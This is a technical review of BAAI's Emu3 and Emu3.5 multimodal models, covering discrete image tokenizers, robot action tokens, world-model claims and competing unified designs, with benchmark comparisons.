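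Zou and colleagues tested discrete tokens by converting the features of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder into tokens with more and more bits per patch, using several codebooks at once. With 14 bits per patch, a small language model averaged 51.2 on eight tests. With 224 bits it averaged 65.3, slightly above the 64.6 it got from the original continuous features. Text reading improved most, with OCRBench rising from 367 to 663, because 14 bits can't hold the detail needed to read small letters.

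Zou and colleagues also found that the rounding error of the features poorly predicts how well a model understands images. One set of tokens had nine times the error of another and still scored 9.5 points higher on average. *VQRAE* (2025), which also converts a pretrained encoder's features into tokens, had attributed a rival model's weaker image understanding to such errors. Zou and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because it varies the tokens while keeping the encoder and the training the same.

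So Emu3's limitations don't come from using discrete tokens as such. But this result doesn't show that BAAI's design is sound, because Zou and colleagues use two pretrained components that Emu3 does without. Their tokens come from a pretrained vision encoder that has to run on every image, and their transformer started as Qwen3, a pretrained language model.

### Can the transformer learn the meaning itself?

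Arguably, Emu3's image tokens don't need to carry meaning in a convenient form. If a person can recognise a kettle in a photograph rebuilt from the tokens, the information must be in them, and a large enough network with enough training should be able to extract it. *TokLIP* (2025) relies on the same idea, leaving pixel-trained tokens unchanged and adding a network that learns to compute CLIP-like features from them. Emu3's transformer has to learn something similar from next-token prediction alone.

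The test in *TokenFlow* gave the language model little chance to learn what CLIP would have supplied. LLaVA-1.5's recipe has about 1.2 million training examples, and its language model had never processed an image before. Emu3's transformer trained on vision tokens from the start, probably with hundreds of millions of images. It scored 68.2 on SEED-Bench, while LLaVA-1.5 scored around 40 with the pixel-trained tokenizers. Qu and colleagues also ran Emu3 on MME's perception questions, where it scored 1,244, about the same as the CLIP-derived VQKD tokens and well above VQGAN's 756. The comparison isn't clean, because Emu3 also had more tokens per image and better training data. Still, a gap of almost 30 points on SEED-Bench is hard to explain unless the transformer learned much of what CLIP would have supplied.

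It is less clear whether Emu3 learned enough, because its losses to LLaVA-1.6 could come from weaker vision or from weaker language. LLaVA-1.6 started with a pretrained language model and Emu3 didn't. An experiment by Qu and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They kept the largest TokenFlow tokenizer and replaced the Vicuna-13B language model with the stronger Qwen-2.5-14B. Scores rose by 7.9 points on MMBench, 7.5 on MM-Vet and 4.5 on MMMU, but barely changed on VQAv2 and GQA.

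Emu3's deficits on MMBench, MM-Vet and MMMU may therefore come largely from weaker language and knowledge. That explanation works less well for VQAv2 and GQA, where Emu3 trails by 6.7 and 3.9 points although both models trained on the related images. These tests use simple questions about ordinary photographs, such as what someone is holding, so the more likely cause is that Emu3 recognises objects and their relations less reliably than a system with CLIP. This evidence is indirect. A proper test would train two transformers from scratch on the same data, one with image tokens trained only to reconstruct pixels and one with tokens that also carry meaning, but BAAI hasn't published one.

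### SigLIP as a teacher for Emu3.5

For Emu3.5, BAAI no longer left all of this to the transformer. It trained the tokenizer to match features from SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP. Cui and colleagues describe an extra loss that compares the decoder's internal features, partway through rebuilding an image, with SigLIP's features for the original. The decoder works only from the tokens, so it can match SigLIP's features only if the tokens preserve the information those features depend on. This loss would penalize an encoder that discarded the difference between a kettle and a red ball, even if the rebuilt pixels were nearly right.

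BAAI can discard SigLIP once the tokenizer is finished. Only the tokenizer and the transformer run when Emu3.5 reads a photograph, so the model is still encoder-free in that sense. But a vision encoder has now directly helped shape how the model represents images. CLIP influenced the original Emu3's transformer mostly through captions and the choice of pictures, while in Emu3.5, SigLIP also influences which token each patch gets.

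SigLIP can help the transformer only by improving how the tokenizer divides patches into tokens, because the transformer still receives only the tokens' numbers. For example, patches of a kettle might share tokens less often with patches of a car. *TokenFlow* and *AToken* both give reason to expect some improvement from this. BAAI hasn't published a comparison of the tokenizer with and without SigLIP, and without image-understanding scores for Emu3.5, we can't tell how much SigLIP helped.

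## Mixed text-and-image documents and robot actions

Coverage of the *Nature* version describes uses of Emu3 that are not in the preprint. Jin reports that Emu3 can add a description to each part of a video it generates, as in a picture-story book. In the Geopolitechs interview, Huang says BAAI also turned Emu3 into a vision-language-action model, which uses camera images and an instruction to control a robot arm.

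### Documents that alternate text and pictures

Emu3's sequence template already allows mixed documents, because after [EOV] ends an image, the model can continue with text and then predict [SOV] to start another image. But BAAI fine-tuned Emu3-Gen for images and Emu3-Chat for text, and generating a mixed document requires a single model that produces both.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Emu3.5 on 430,000 illustrated stories and 960,000 step-by-step guides to subjects such as cooking and handicrafts. They used Alibaba's Qwen models to add a plan for each guide and reasoning for each picture, so that Emu3.5 would learn to keep long documents consistent. At 720 × 720 pixels, ten pictures in a guide take up 20,250 of the 32,768 tokens in the context, which leaves about 12,500 for text.

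BAAI then had ChatGPT compare Emu3.5's output with that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image:

| Task | Emu3.5 wins | Ties | Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated stories | 49.2% | 10.3% | 40.5% |
| Step-by-step guides | 51.5% | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Exploring a virtual scene | 65.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Planning a robot's task | 67.1% | 2.4% | 30.5% |

Emu3.5's leads on stories and guides are modest, and Cui and colleagues don't say how many examples they are based on. As with the image benchmarks, the results may also overstate Emu3.5's abilities, because its reinforcement learning rewarded stories that image-reading models rated as consistent. Cui and colleagues call these new abilities "under-evaluated".

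### Filling in part of a picture

A next-token model can in principle fill a hole in a picture (inpainting) without any special training. Suppose the kettle is masked in a photograph of a stove. The software keeps the true tokens outside the hole, and the model samples only those inside it, row by row. Each new token can attend to the wall above the hole but not to the burner below it, because the burner's tokens come later in the sequence. The new kettle may therefore float beside the burner. Diffusion models don't have this problem, since they can use everything around the hole at every step.

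Emu3.5 gets around it by treating inpainting as editing. It takes the masked picture and the instruction first, then draws a complete new picture, so every new token can attend to the burner. This requires training, and BAAI used about 27 million examples of editing and similar tasks in pre-training alone. On the six local-editing tasks in ICE-Bench, which include inpainting, Emu3.5 scored 0.613, Gemini 0.617 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 0.587.

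### How an arm movement becomes a token

A robot arm needs continuous commands, typically seven numbers at each time step: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Huang says the *Nature* model uses discrete codes for these numbers, as it does for words and images, but he doesn't explain how the codes work.

A closely related system shows one way to do it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*, describe UniVLA, which several BAAI researchers helped build from Emu3's parameters. It has the same transformer design and the same kind of vision tokenizer. For actions it uses FAST, a tokenizer that works on a short stretch of movement at once and applies the discrete cosine transform to each of the arm's numbers:

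$$X_k=s_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N},\qquad s_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad s_{k>0}=\sqrt{2/N}$$

Here $x_n$ is the movement at step $n$, and $X_k$ measures how strongly the movement varies at frequency $k$. JPEG uses the same transform to compress photographs.

Suppose the arm moves left toward a block and slows down as it gets close, with movements of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over four steps. The transform gives 1.000, 0.446, 0.000 and 0.032. Multiplying by 10 and rounding gives 10, 4, 0 and 0. The last two are zero because a smooth movement has little high-frequency content. When the robot's software reverses the calculation, it gets 0.76, 0.61, 0.39 and 0.24, which is close to the original movement. After rounding, FAST merges common combinations of numbers into single tokens, much as a text tokenizer merges common combinations of letters.

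FAST's vocabulary has 1,024 tokens. Wang and colleagues assigned them the last 1,024 numbers in the language tokenizer's list, so the transformer's vocabulary didn't have to grow. For the instruction "push the red block left", the sequence looks like this:

```
push the red block left
[boi] 725 vision tokens [eoi] [boa] action tokens [eoa]
[boi] 725 vision tokens [eoi] [boa]
```

The markers show where an image or an action begins and ends. Of the 725 vision tokens, 625 come from a 200 × 200 camera view of the whole scene and 100 from an 80 × 80 camera on the arm's wrist. The first row contains recent images and actions, and the second row contains the current images. After the last [boa], the model predicts tokens for the next ten movements, and FAST's decoder turns them back into commands. New camera images then replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats.

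UniVLA only has to generate the action tokens, so it avoids most of the delay that makes Emu3 slow at generating images. *UniviewVLA* (2026), a later system with the same basic design, predicts extra camera views before it acts, but it limits the delay by predicting a compact set of tokens about motion instead of complete views.

### Five tasks in a row

BAAI tested the *Nature* model on CALVIN, a benchmark with a simulated arm and 34 tasks, such as opening a drawer or moving a block. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that the model receives chains of five instructions, and the score is the average number it completes in a row. A model that fails the first task in a chain scores zero for that chain.

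Huang says in the Geopolitechs interview that the *Nature* model does as well on CALVIN as models designed for robots, but he gives no score. The figures below are for UniVLA and the competing models that Wang and colleagues list. CALVIN has four environments, A to D. In the easier test, the model trains on all four. In the harder one, it trains only on A, B and C and is tested on D.

| Model | Trained on A, B, C and D | Trained on A, B and C |
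|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 4.63 | 4.41 |
| RoboVLMs | 4.49 | 4.25 |
| Seer-Large | – | 4.28 |
| UP-VLA | 4.42 | 4.08 |
| GR-1 | 4.21 | 3.06 |

The score is the sum of the shares of chains in which the model completes at least one task, at least two, and so on. For UniVLA in the easier test, that is

$$0.985+0.961+0.931+0.899+0.851\approx4.63$$

It finished all five tasks in 85% of chains, which takes a success rate of about 97% per task.

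Huang also counts it as an advantage that BAAI's approach doesn't need the additional video training that some others do. But Wang and colleagues first trained UniVLA to predict 622,000 robot videos, and without that stage its score in their comparison fell from 4.61 to 1.46. The score recovered to 4.42 when they skipped the stage but penalised errors on vision tokens as well as action tokens while teaching the model to act. UniVLA also started from Emu3's first training stage, which contained no video. A model that started from the finished Emu3 might need less extra training, though Huang doesn't specify the starting point for BAAI's approach.

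The CALVIN results also don't show whether next-token prediction is better than diffusion for robots. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (2025), which generates future images and actions together by discrete denoising, scored 4.64 on the easier test. Its results table lists UniVLA at only 4.26, but that version didn't use earlier camera images. The full version scored 4.63, practically the same as the diffusion model.

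### Emu3.5 draws the finished steps

For Emu3.5, BAAI replaced motor commands with coarser plans. Cui and colleagues divide a long task into subtasks, each with a written instruction and a keyframe, an image of the scene when that subtask is complete. To fold a T-shirt, the model might write "fold the left sleeve inward", generate an image of the shirt with its left sleeve folded, and then move on to the right sleeve. Another system still has to work out how the robot's arm should move between keyframes.

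The training set has 973,000 examples, of which 920,000 come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. Software picked out frames where the arm moved a lot or the gripper changed, and Qwen2.5-VL grouped them into subtasks and described each one. BAAI also started some examples partway through a task so that Emu3.5 would learn to continue from any point.

The test covered five types of robot and more than 50 tasks, with 3 to 13 steps each. Emu3.5 won 67.1% of the comparisons with Gemini. With 331 examples, the margin of error is about 5 points, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. (The paper's breakdown into 10 new photographs, 109 validation examples and 192 altered images adds up to only 311, but the percentages fit 331.) However, Emu3.5 had trained on recordings like these, and nothing in the paper suggests that Gemini had. ChatGPT judged the plans by their text and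 pictures, including whether they obeyed physical laws. No robot carried them out, so a plan could win with a picture of a folded shirt that no arm could have produced from the previous step. In CALVIN, a simulated robot has to complete the task, such as opening a drawer.

### Does predicting tokens produce a world model?

BAAI launched Emu3 in October 2024 as a "native multimodal world model", and Cui and colleagues also call Emu3.5 a world model. In robotics, the term usually means a model that estimates

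$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

the probability of the world's next state, given its present state and an action. Emu3 fits this loosely if the video so far stands for the state and an instruction stands for the action, which is how Wang and colleagues apply the idea in UniVLA.

Huang thinks that every intelligent system "uses the past to infer the future", and that next-token prediction trains this ability on any data that can become tokens. He says that with more parameters, data and computing power, Emu3.5 began to predict spatial relationships and cause and effect in the physical world. He believes the method can lead to a full world model, but not from internet text and images alone, which contain little about whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass, for example. He wants to add data from scientific experiments and even molecular measurements, and he accepts that much of the necessary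 data is still missing.

Cui and colleagues offer some support for the claim about scale. During Emu3.5's first training stage, its loss on held-out data kept falling, even for kinds of documents that weren't in the training set. The model was getting better at prediction in general, but the loss doesn't separate predicting physical motion, such as the path of a falling cup, from predicting visual details, such as the pattern on wallpaper.

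UniVLA is a better test because a robot's actions either succeed or fail. Wang and colleagues gave it different kinds of extra training before teaching it to act, then tested it on CALVIN and on SimplerEnv, a simulator for models trained on recordings of real robots.

| Extra training | CALVIN | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 0% |
| Predict actions | 0.52 | 0% |
| Predict an image from an instruction | 3.79 | 6.3% |
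| Predict video without an instruction | 3.59 | 17.7% |
| Predict video from an instruction | 4.61 | 64.6% |

On CALVIN, training on still images produced about three quarters of the best method's gain, so much of the benefit probably came from exposure to robot scenes. On SimplerEnv, still images hardly helped, and success rose above 18% only when the model predicted video from an instruction. This is evidence that predicting vision tokens can teach a model something useful about what actions do. However, it covers only short tabletop tasks, so it falls far short of showing a general model of the physical world.

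### BAAI's turn to the "next physical state"

By June 2026, BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, was arguing for a different target: predicting the next physical state. *对话智源王仲远* (Dong Yuqing, 2026), an interview for the news site ifeng, quotes him as saying that video generation doesn't amount to a world model. He argues that a world model should get the physics right, trace effects to the actions that caused them, and stay consistent over long periods. He points out that a video generator will readily show pigs flying, and worries that a robot controlled by such a model might think it could fly too.

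Wang Zhongyuan's example of flying pigs isn't a very good objection, because people can imagine them too, and a model that draws them on request may still predict correctly what a real pig will do. His other example is stronger. Jia Jiye (2026) reports in *智源研究院院长王仲远*, for China Youth Daily, that Wang asked his audience to compare a sealed bottle of water with a full cup of coffee at the edge of a table. People know that if the two fall, the bottle will land with a thud and the coffee will go everywhere. Wang says current models don't predict this well.

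Next-token prediction does give a model some training signal for learning the difference, since spilled coffee changes many vision tokens. But the model needs enough examples of falling bottles and cups, and it gets no direct information about weight or force. Wang Zhongyuan told ifeng that the Emu models had started with only text, images and video, without sound or action.

BAAI's new model, Physis-v0.1, is supposed to fill these gaps. According to the Securities Times, it predicts physical states in a latent space, an internal numerical representation, instead of predicting pixels and frames. An encoder produces these states from video, depth images, 3D point clouds, and force and touch sensors. At a press briefing, Wang Zhongyuan showed early results, including a clock that still had the right time after being moved out of view and back. He described the model as very early and compared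 the field to deep learning in 2012. A few demonstrations aren't enough to tell whether Physis predicts physics better than Emu3.5.

He called this "both a continuation and a new extension" of the earlier work. Some of the Emu team now work on world models, and he still describes Emu3 as one. He also said BAAI had largely worked out the multimodal approach by early 2026 and was leaving the rest to industry.

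The technical change is larger than he suggests. He criticises video generators for learning only what pixels show of the world, and vision-language-action models for learning only what language describes. Both criticisms apply to Emu3, which learned from text and from tokens designed to reconstruct pixels. BAAI has kept the idea of learning by predicting what comes next, but no longer considers the next text or vision token a sufficient target for a model of the physical world.

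## Other ways to build one model that both reads and draws images

Emu3 uses the same discrete tokens to read and draw images, and it learns both tasks by next-token prediction. Other groups have built models without shared discrete tokens, without pure next-token prediction, or without either. The main alternatives differ in how they feed images into the transformer, how they generate new images, and which training loss they use.

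| Design | Image going in | Image coming out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete tokens, as in Emu3 | Discrete tokens | The same kind of tokens | Next-token for everything |
| Hybrid | Continuous vectors | The same kind of vectors | Next-token for text, diffusion or flow for images |
| Separate inputs | Vision-encoder vectors | Discrete tokens or a compressed grid | Next-token for text, either kind for images |
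| Raw pixels | Pixel patches | Pixel patches | Next-token for text, flow for images |
| Fully continuous | Vision-encoder vectors | The same kind of vectors | Flow for everything |

### Next-token prediction for text, diffusion for images

Meta's Transfusion, released a month before Emu3, started the line of hybrid models. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of network that compresses images for Stable Diffusion, to turn each image into a grid of continuous numbers. Unlike Emu3's tokenizer, the VAE doesn't round these numbers to the nearest codebook entry. Text tokens attend only to earlier positions, while all positions within an image attend to each other.

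Most later hybrids use flow matching. Training blends the clean grid $x$ with noise $\epsilon$, and the network estimates the direction $v$ that leads from the noise to the image:

$$z_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon,\qquad v=x-\epsilon$$

Suppose one number in the grid is 0.8 and its noise is −0.2. At $t=0.5$ the blend is 0.3, and the correct direction is 1.0. Moving from 0.3 in that direction for the remaining half of the way gives 0.8. The full loss adds this task to the usual one for text:

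$$L=-\lambda_{\text{text}}\sum_i\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})+\lambda_{\text{image}}\,\lVert\hat v-v\rVert^2$$

Transfusion's diffusion loss penalizes a nearly correct estimate only slightly, unlike Emu3's cross-entropy. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its recipe scaled significantly better than a language model trained on discrete image tokens. Adding layers that only images pass through also allowed the model to compress an image to just 16 patches.

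The hybrid's drawback is that training it requires balancing two different kinds of loss. Tong and colleagues tried replacing fixed loss weights with ones that adjust at every training step. Their best model's score on DPG-Bench, the test with long prompts, rose from 0.570 to 0.612, but its text perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, worsened from 15.06 to 15.36.

*Show-o* (2024) drew images by filling in masked discrete tokens. Its successor, *Show-o2* (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025), instead uses continuous vectors from the VAE of Wan2.1, a video model. A 432 × 432 image becomes 729 positions, a quarter of the 2,916 tokens that Emu3's tokenizer would produce. The model processes each position in two ways. Layers initialized from the vision encoder SigLIP are trained to imitate its features even on noisy grids, while a simple projection keeps fine detail. A small network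 then merges the two results.

The merged vectors enter a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5. One output branch predicts text tokens and another estimates the flow direction for images. The first stage of training changes only the parts added to the language model, so Show-o2 keeps its language ability without a huge text collection. Reusing the drawing branch of a smaller version helped shorten training of the 7-billion-parameter version to two and a half days on 128 H100 chips.

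That version beats Emu3 at both drawing and reading images, scoring 86.14 against 80.60 on DPG-Bench and 48.9 against 31.6 on MMMU, the test of university-level problems. It also draws in far fewer steps. The smaller version scored 84.6 on DPG-Bench with 25 steps and 84.8 with 50, while Emu3 needs thousands. But Show-o2 contains a pretrained language model and layers taken from a pretrained vision encoder, and Emu3 was unusual for using neither. It is unclear how much of Show-o2's lead comes from those parts and how much from flow matching.

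The two models are more evenly matched on video. The smaller Show-o2 has a VBench total of 81.34, slightly above Emu3's 80.96. People in its clips do what the prompt asks much more often (95.20 against 77.71), but its clips have far less motion (40.83 against 79.27). Show-o2 was trained on two-second clips of 17 frames, and Xie and colleagues left video out of the larger version because of the cost. They also found that the model was bad at drawing text, which they attribute to a shortage of images containing text in their data.

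### Where Rho-1 belongs

Reka's *Rho-1* (2026), a research preview from 5 October, is a hybrid model that handles text and images differently. It has 19 billion parameters, more than Emu3, and was trained from scratch. Reka's diagram shows one output branch that predicts the next text token and another that removes noise from continuous image vectors, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Reka describes text, vision and robot actions as "tokens within a single context window", but it uses "token" for any item in the sequence, not only for entries from a fixed list as in Emu3.

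The model processes finished text and images in an "understanding stream" and the picture being drawn in a "generation stream", with attention shared between them. A distilled version needs only eight denoising passes. In a recorded session, the model drew a lighthouse, put a box around it, turned the picture into a video, changed the weather to a snowstorm and described the difference between the two videos. We can't tell from one session how often this works. With Emu3, the drawing would need Emu3-Gen and the description would need Emu3-Chat.

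### Separate inputs for reading and drawing

DeepSeek's Janus models keep Emu3's next-token loss but use separate image representations for reading and drawing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Janus-Pro* that the two tasks need different representations, and that sharing one often makes a model worse at reading images.

When Janus-Pro reads a 384 × 384 photograph, its SigLIP encoder turns the image into 576 continuous vectors, and a small adaptor network converts them for the language model. When it draws, it uses a separate output layer to predict 576 discrete tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries. A second adaptor feeds each predicted token's codebook vector back into the language model. This gives Janus-Pro a small advantage over Emu3, whose transformer receives only the token's number.

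| | Emu3 | Show-o2 | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the language model | 8 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DPG-Bench | 80.60 | 86.14 | 84.19 |
| MMBench | 58.5 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| SEED-Bench | 68.2 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| MMMU | 31.6 | 48.9 | 41.0 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.0 |

The Emu3 column combines two fine-tuned models, and its GenEval score, like Show-o2's, uses rewritten prompts.

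Janus-Pro reads images much better than Emu3, as expected, since it uses SigLIP and a pretrained language model. Its drawing scores are less trustworthy, because its pictures did badly in Artificial Analysis's public vote. Chen and colleagues say that its 384 × 384 resolution is too low for reading fine print and, together with the tokenizer's losses, leaves small faces short of detail. About half of the image-generation data in its main training stage was synthetic, which they found made the pictures more stable and better looking.

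Because of this split, Janus-Pro would also have to turn its image tokens into pixels and run those through SigLIP to answer questions about a picture it has just drawn. Emu3 doesn't need this conversion because it uses the same tokens for reading and drawing images.

Separate inputs also work with diffusion. *UniSpace* (2026) explains that BAGEL reads with vectors from a vision encoder and draws with a VAE's grid, and that attention connects the two pathways. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, and Xie and colleagues list it at 0.88 on GenEval and 55.3 on MMMU, above everything in the table. These scores don't show that the split is necessary, though, and *UniSpace* itself uses a single representation built from a pretrained vision encoder.

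### Six image representations under the same conditions

Comparing scores from such different systems can't show which design is best. The March 2026 pretraining study by Tong and colleagues, from Meta and New York University, is more useful because it changed one thing at a time.

They trained hybrid transformers from random parameters, with next-token prediction for text and flow matching for images. About 1.5 billion parameters were active for each token. The image representation came from a frozen encoder, and they compared three kinds:

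- **VAE grids**, from Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, which learned to rebuild images.
- **Semantic features**, from SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text, and from DINOv2 and WebSSL, which learned from images alone.
- **Raw pixels**, cut into patches of 14 × 14.

Every image took up 256 positions. None of the six representations was discrete, so the study's results don't directly apply to Emu3's tokens, which are discrete. The study cites Emu3 only as earlier work.

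The semantic encoders beat the VAEs at both reading and drawing. Only the drawing result was surprising, because developers had widely assumed that good pictures need a representation made for rebuilding pixels. In one comparison, models scored 0.470 on DPG-Bench with Stable Diffusion's VAE, 0.498 with FLUX.1's and 0.570 with SigLIP 2. (Emu3's 80.60 would be 0.806 on this scale, but the models in this comparison were small and tested straight after pre-training.) On WISE, which tests whether pictures reflect knowledge of science and culture, the models with semantic encoders scored three to four times as high as those with VAEs. Text prediction was about equally good with all six encoders.

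They also tried the BAGEL arrangement, with SigLIP 2 for reading and Stable Diffusion's VAE for drawing. It did worse than SigLIP 2 alone on both text prediction and DPG-Bench. In another version, a learned router sent each token to a few of many small networks. The router used nearly the same networks for reading images as for drawing them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. This is fairly strong evidence that the two jobs don't inherently conflict, though it doesn't test Janus's combination of SigLIP with discrete tokens.

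The result has limits. Only the transformer was trained from scratch, while the semantic encoder had already learned a lot about what is in pictures. To keep the comparison even, the researchers packed the VAE grids' usual 1,024 positions into 256, which may have hurt the VAEs' results. DPG-Bench and GenEval also don't test whether small print is legible. When Tong and colleagues rebuilt images from SigLIP 2's features, accuracy fell from 29.6 dB at the first layer to 20.9 dB at the last, which their models use. A VAE may still be better for a model that has to draw posters or preserve a customer's face.

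The study also offers evidence on whether learning to draw helps or harms a model's other abilities, a question BAAI left open. At equal compute, the combined model predicted text about as well as a text-only model and drew slightly better than an image-only one. Models answered questions about images better after training on 20 billion tokens of relevant data plus 80 billion of general text, video or captioned images than after training on 100 billion tokens of relevant data alone. Adding video without any text did not harm the model's language ability, but adding captions harmed it slightly, apparently because they read so differently from ordinary web text.

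### Vision needs more data than language

For a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. Tong and colleagues varied this split at several budgets and recorded where the error was lowest. If $C$ is the compute, the best number of parameters grows as $C^a$ and the best number of tokens as $C^b$:

| | Parameters, $a$ | Tokens, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
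| Language | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Vision | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The best use of 100 times the compute for language is to train a model with about 9 times the parameters on about 11 times the data. For vision, it is to train a model with about 5.5 times the parameters on about 18 times the data.

A unified model has only one size, so it can't follow both rules. According to the study, the ratio of vision data to language data needed grows with model size $N$ as $N^{0.57}$. That ratio is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion, though the trillion-parameter figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments. A mixture of experts, which routes tokens to specialised networks, narrowed the gap, with token exponents of 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. It lets the model store more for language without using more computation per token.

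The same formula would multiply the relative need for vision data by about 2.2 as the model grows from Emu3's 8.5 billion parameters to Emu3.5's 34.1 billion. That fits BAAI's turn to tens of millions of internet videos. But the formula's exponents come from flow matching on SigLIP 2 features, and the exponents for discrete tokens may well be different.

### Drawing directly in pixels

Several 2026 models remove both the VAE and the vision encoder. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) feeds words and patches of raw pixels into one transformer, and a small output network predicts pixel patches directly. *Tuna-2* (2026) does much the same with a flow-matching branch, and *PixelUMM* (2026) extends the idea to video by cutting the video into blocks that span several frames. These models are hybrids because they keep the next-token loss for text but predict pixels for images.

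Working directly with pixels removes the limit that worries critics of Emu3 most, since no other network discards information before the image reaches the transformer. But the transformer has to learn everything about images itself, and drawing in pixels creates other problems. For example, *SenseNova-U1* has to adjust the noise strength to the picture's size, because the same noise hides a large picture less than a small one.

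*Tuna-2* claims in its title that pixel embeddings beat vision encoders. In smaller experiments by Tong and colleagues, models given raw pixels drew worse than models given semantic features, though they came fairly close at answering questions. Tong and colleagues think more data and compute might close the gap. If so, pixels are a reasonable choice for a large laboratory but not for a small team.

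### One flow loss for words and pictures

In November 2026 the technology site 机器之心 reported on what it called a third route for multimodal models, one with neither image tokens nor a dual system (*不做Token化，也不搞双系统！多模态模型有了第三条路*, 2026). *Multimodal Flow* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, MF-1, which reverses Emu3's approach by treating text like images instead of images like text.

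A frozen language encoder, T5-small, converts each block of eight text tokens into continuous vectors, and a frozen SigLIP 2 converts each image into a 16 × 16 grid of vectors. The transformer takes these blocks in order and generates the next one, text or image, by starting from noise and following a learned flow. Separate decoders turn the results back into text or pixels. A single flow-matching loss trains the whole transformer, so there are no longer two kinds of loss to balance.

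MF-1 has 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens. It scored 0.82 on GenEval and 83.44 on DPG-Bench, both above Emu3. It did better than Emu3 on MMBench (67.2 against 58.5) and worse on SEED-Bench (62.4 against 68.2). These results are impressive for a model a fifth of Emu3's size, even though its final training included pictures from DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o.

Tao and colleagues also trained three designs with the same data and number of trainable parameters:

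| Design | GenEval | VQAv2 | GQA | MMBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flow (Multimodal Flow) | 0.71 | 69.0 | 55.6 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
| Hybrid (like Transfusion) | 0.67 | 68.5 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 31.3 |
| All discrete (like Chameleon) | 0.37 | 56.4 | 45.8 | 38.4 | 42.4 |

Part of the discrete model's large deficit must come from its image representation, not only from its use of discrete tokens. The flow and hybrid models received SigLIP 2 features, while the discrete model received Janus's tokens, which came from a tokenizer trained to rebuild pixels. Tao and colleagues' tests show that semantic features beat VAE grids even when the loss stays the same. A fair comparison would have given the discrete model tokens made from SigLIP 2 features. The hybrid nearly matches the flow model on VQAv2 but scores not far above chance on SEED-Bench, which suggests that it struggles more with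 multiple-choice questions than with understanding images.

MF-1 is a promising research result but not yet ready to build a product on, and the biggest doubt about it concerns language. In the question-answering tests, it took 16 denoising steps to write eight tokens, while an ordinary language model takes eight steps. Tao and colleagues judge its writing mainly by how well GPT-2 predicts it, which tests fluency but not reasoning or knowledge. They leave video and longer mixed documents to future work.

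### The case for discrete tokens

With discrete tokens, a model can train on every kind of data using one loss, and the software for training and serving language models works almost unchanged. *Kelix Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives this compatibility as a main reason for choosing discrete tokens.

*Apertus 1.5* converts its images and audio to tokens once, before training, so no vision encoder runs while the model learns. Its first multimodal stage processed 5,474 tokens per second on each chip, about the same as the 5,300 to 5,500 of text-only runs. A team could also compute SigLIP 2's features in advance, but they would take much more storage. One 224 × 224 image becomes 256 vectors of 1,152 numbers, or about 590 kilobytes at two bytes per number. That is about four times the size of the raw pixels and 400 times the 1.5 kilobytes that Emu3's tokens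 would take.

Next-token models are also simpler to train after the main phase. Preference methods such as DPO need the probability of a whole picture, which these models provide directly. Developers of diffusion models have to approximate that probability or adapt the method. BAAI could apply DPO to Emu3, and reinforcement learning to Emu3.5, much as it would to a chatbot.

Developers still use this approach. Zou and colleagues cite Meituan's LongCat-Next, which represents images with several levels of discrete codes. *MoETok* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model with one next-token loss and reports the best overall GenEval and DPG-Bench scores among the autoregressive models it compared.

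### The case against them

Rounding to a codebook loses information that later training can't recover, and keeping more of that information requires longer sequences, which make drawing slower. Continuous vectors ease this trade-off because each position can hold hundreds of exact numbers.

This objection is serious, but people often overstate it. Continuous representations lose information too. Images rebuilt from SigLIP 2's last layer scored 20.9 dB, while Emu3's tokenizer reached 26.55 dB in the *Apertus 1.5* tests. The images and their sizes differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Using more codes per position also helps. *Kelix Technical Report* uses several codebooks at once and reports that its model reads images about as well as continuous models do. Faster decoding methods have also removed much of the waiting time.

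For a team with a modest budget that needs to read images accurately and draw them quickly, something like Show-o2 is probably the best choice, because its code is public and most of its expensive parts already exist. Discrete tokens suit a group that already trains large language models, plans a lot of reinforcement learning, or wants text, pictures and robot actions in one sequence. Such a group would be better off copying Emu3's training format but not its tokenizer, because models whose tokens also carry meaning have since done much better at reading images.
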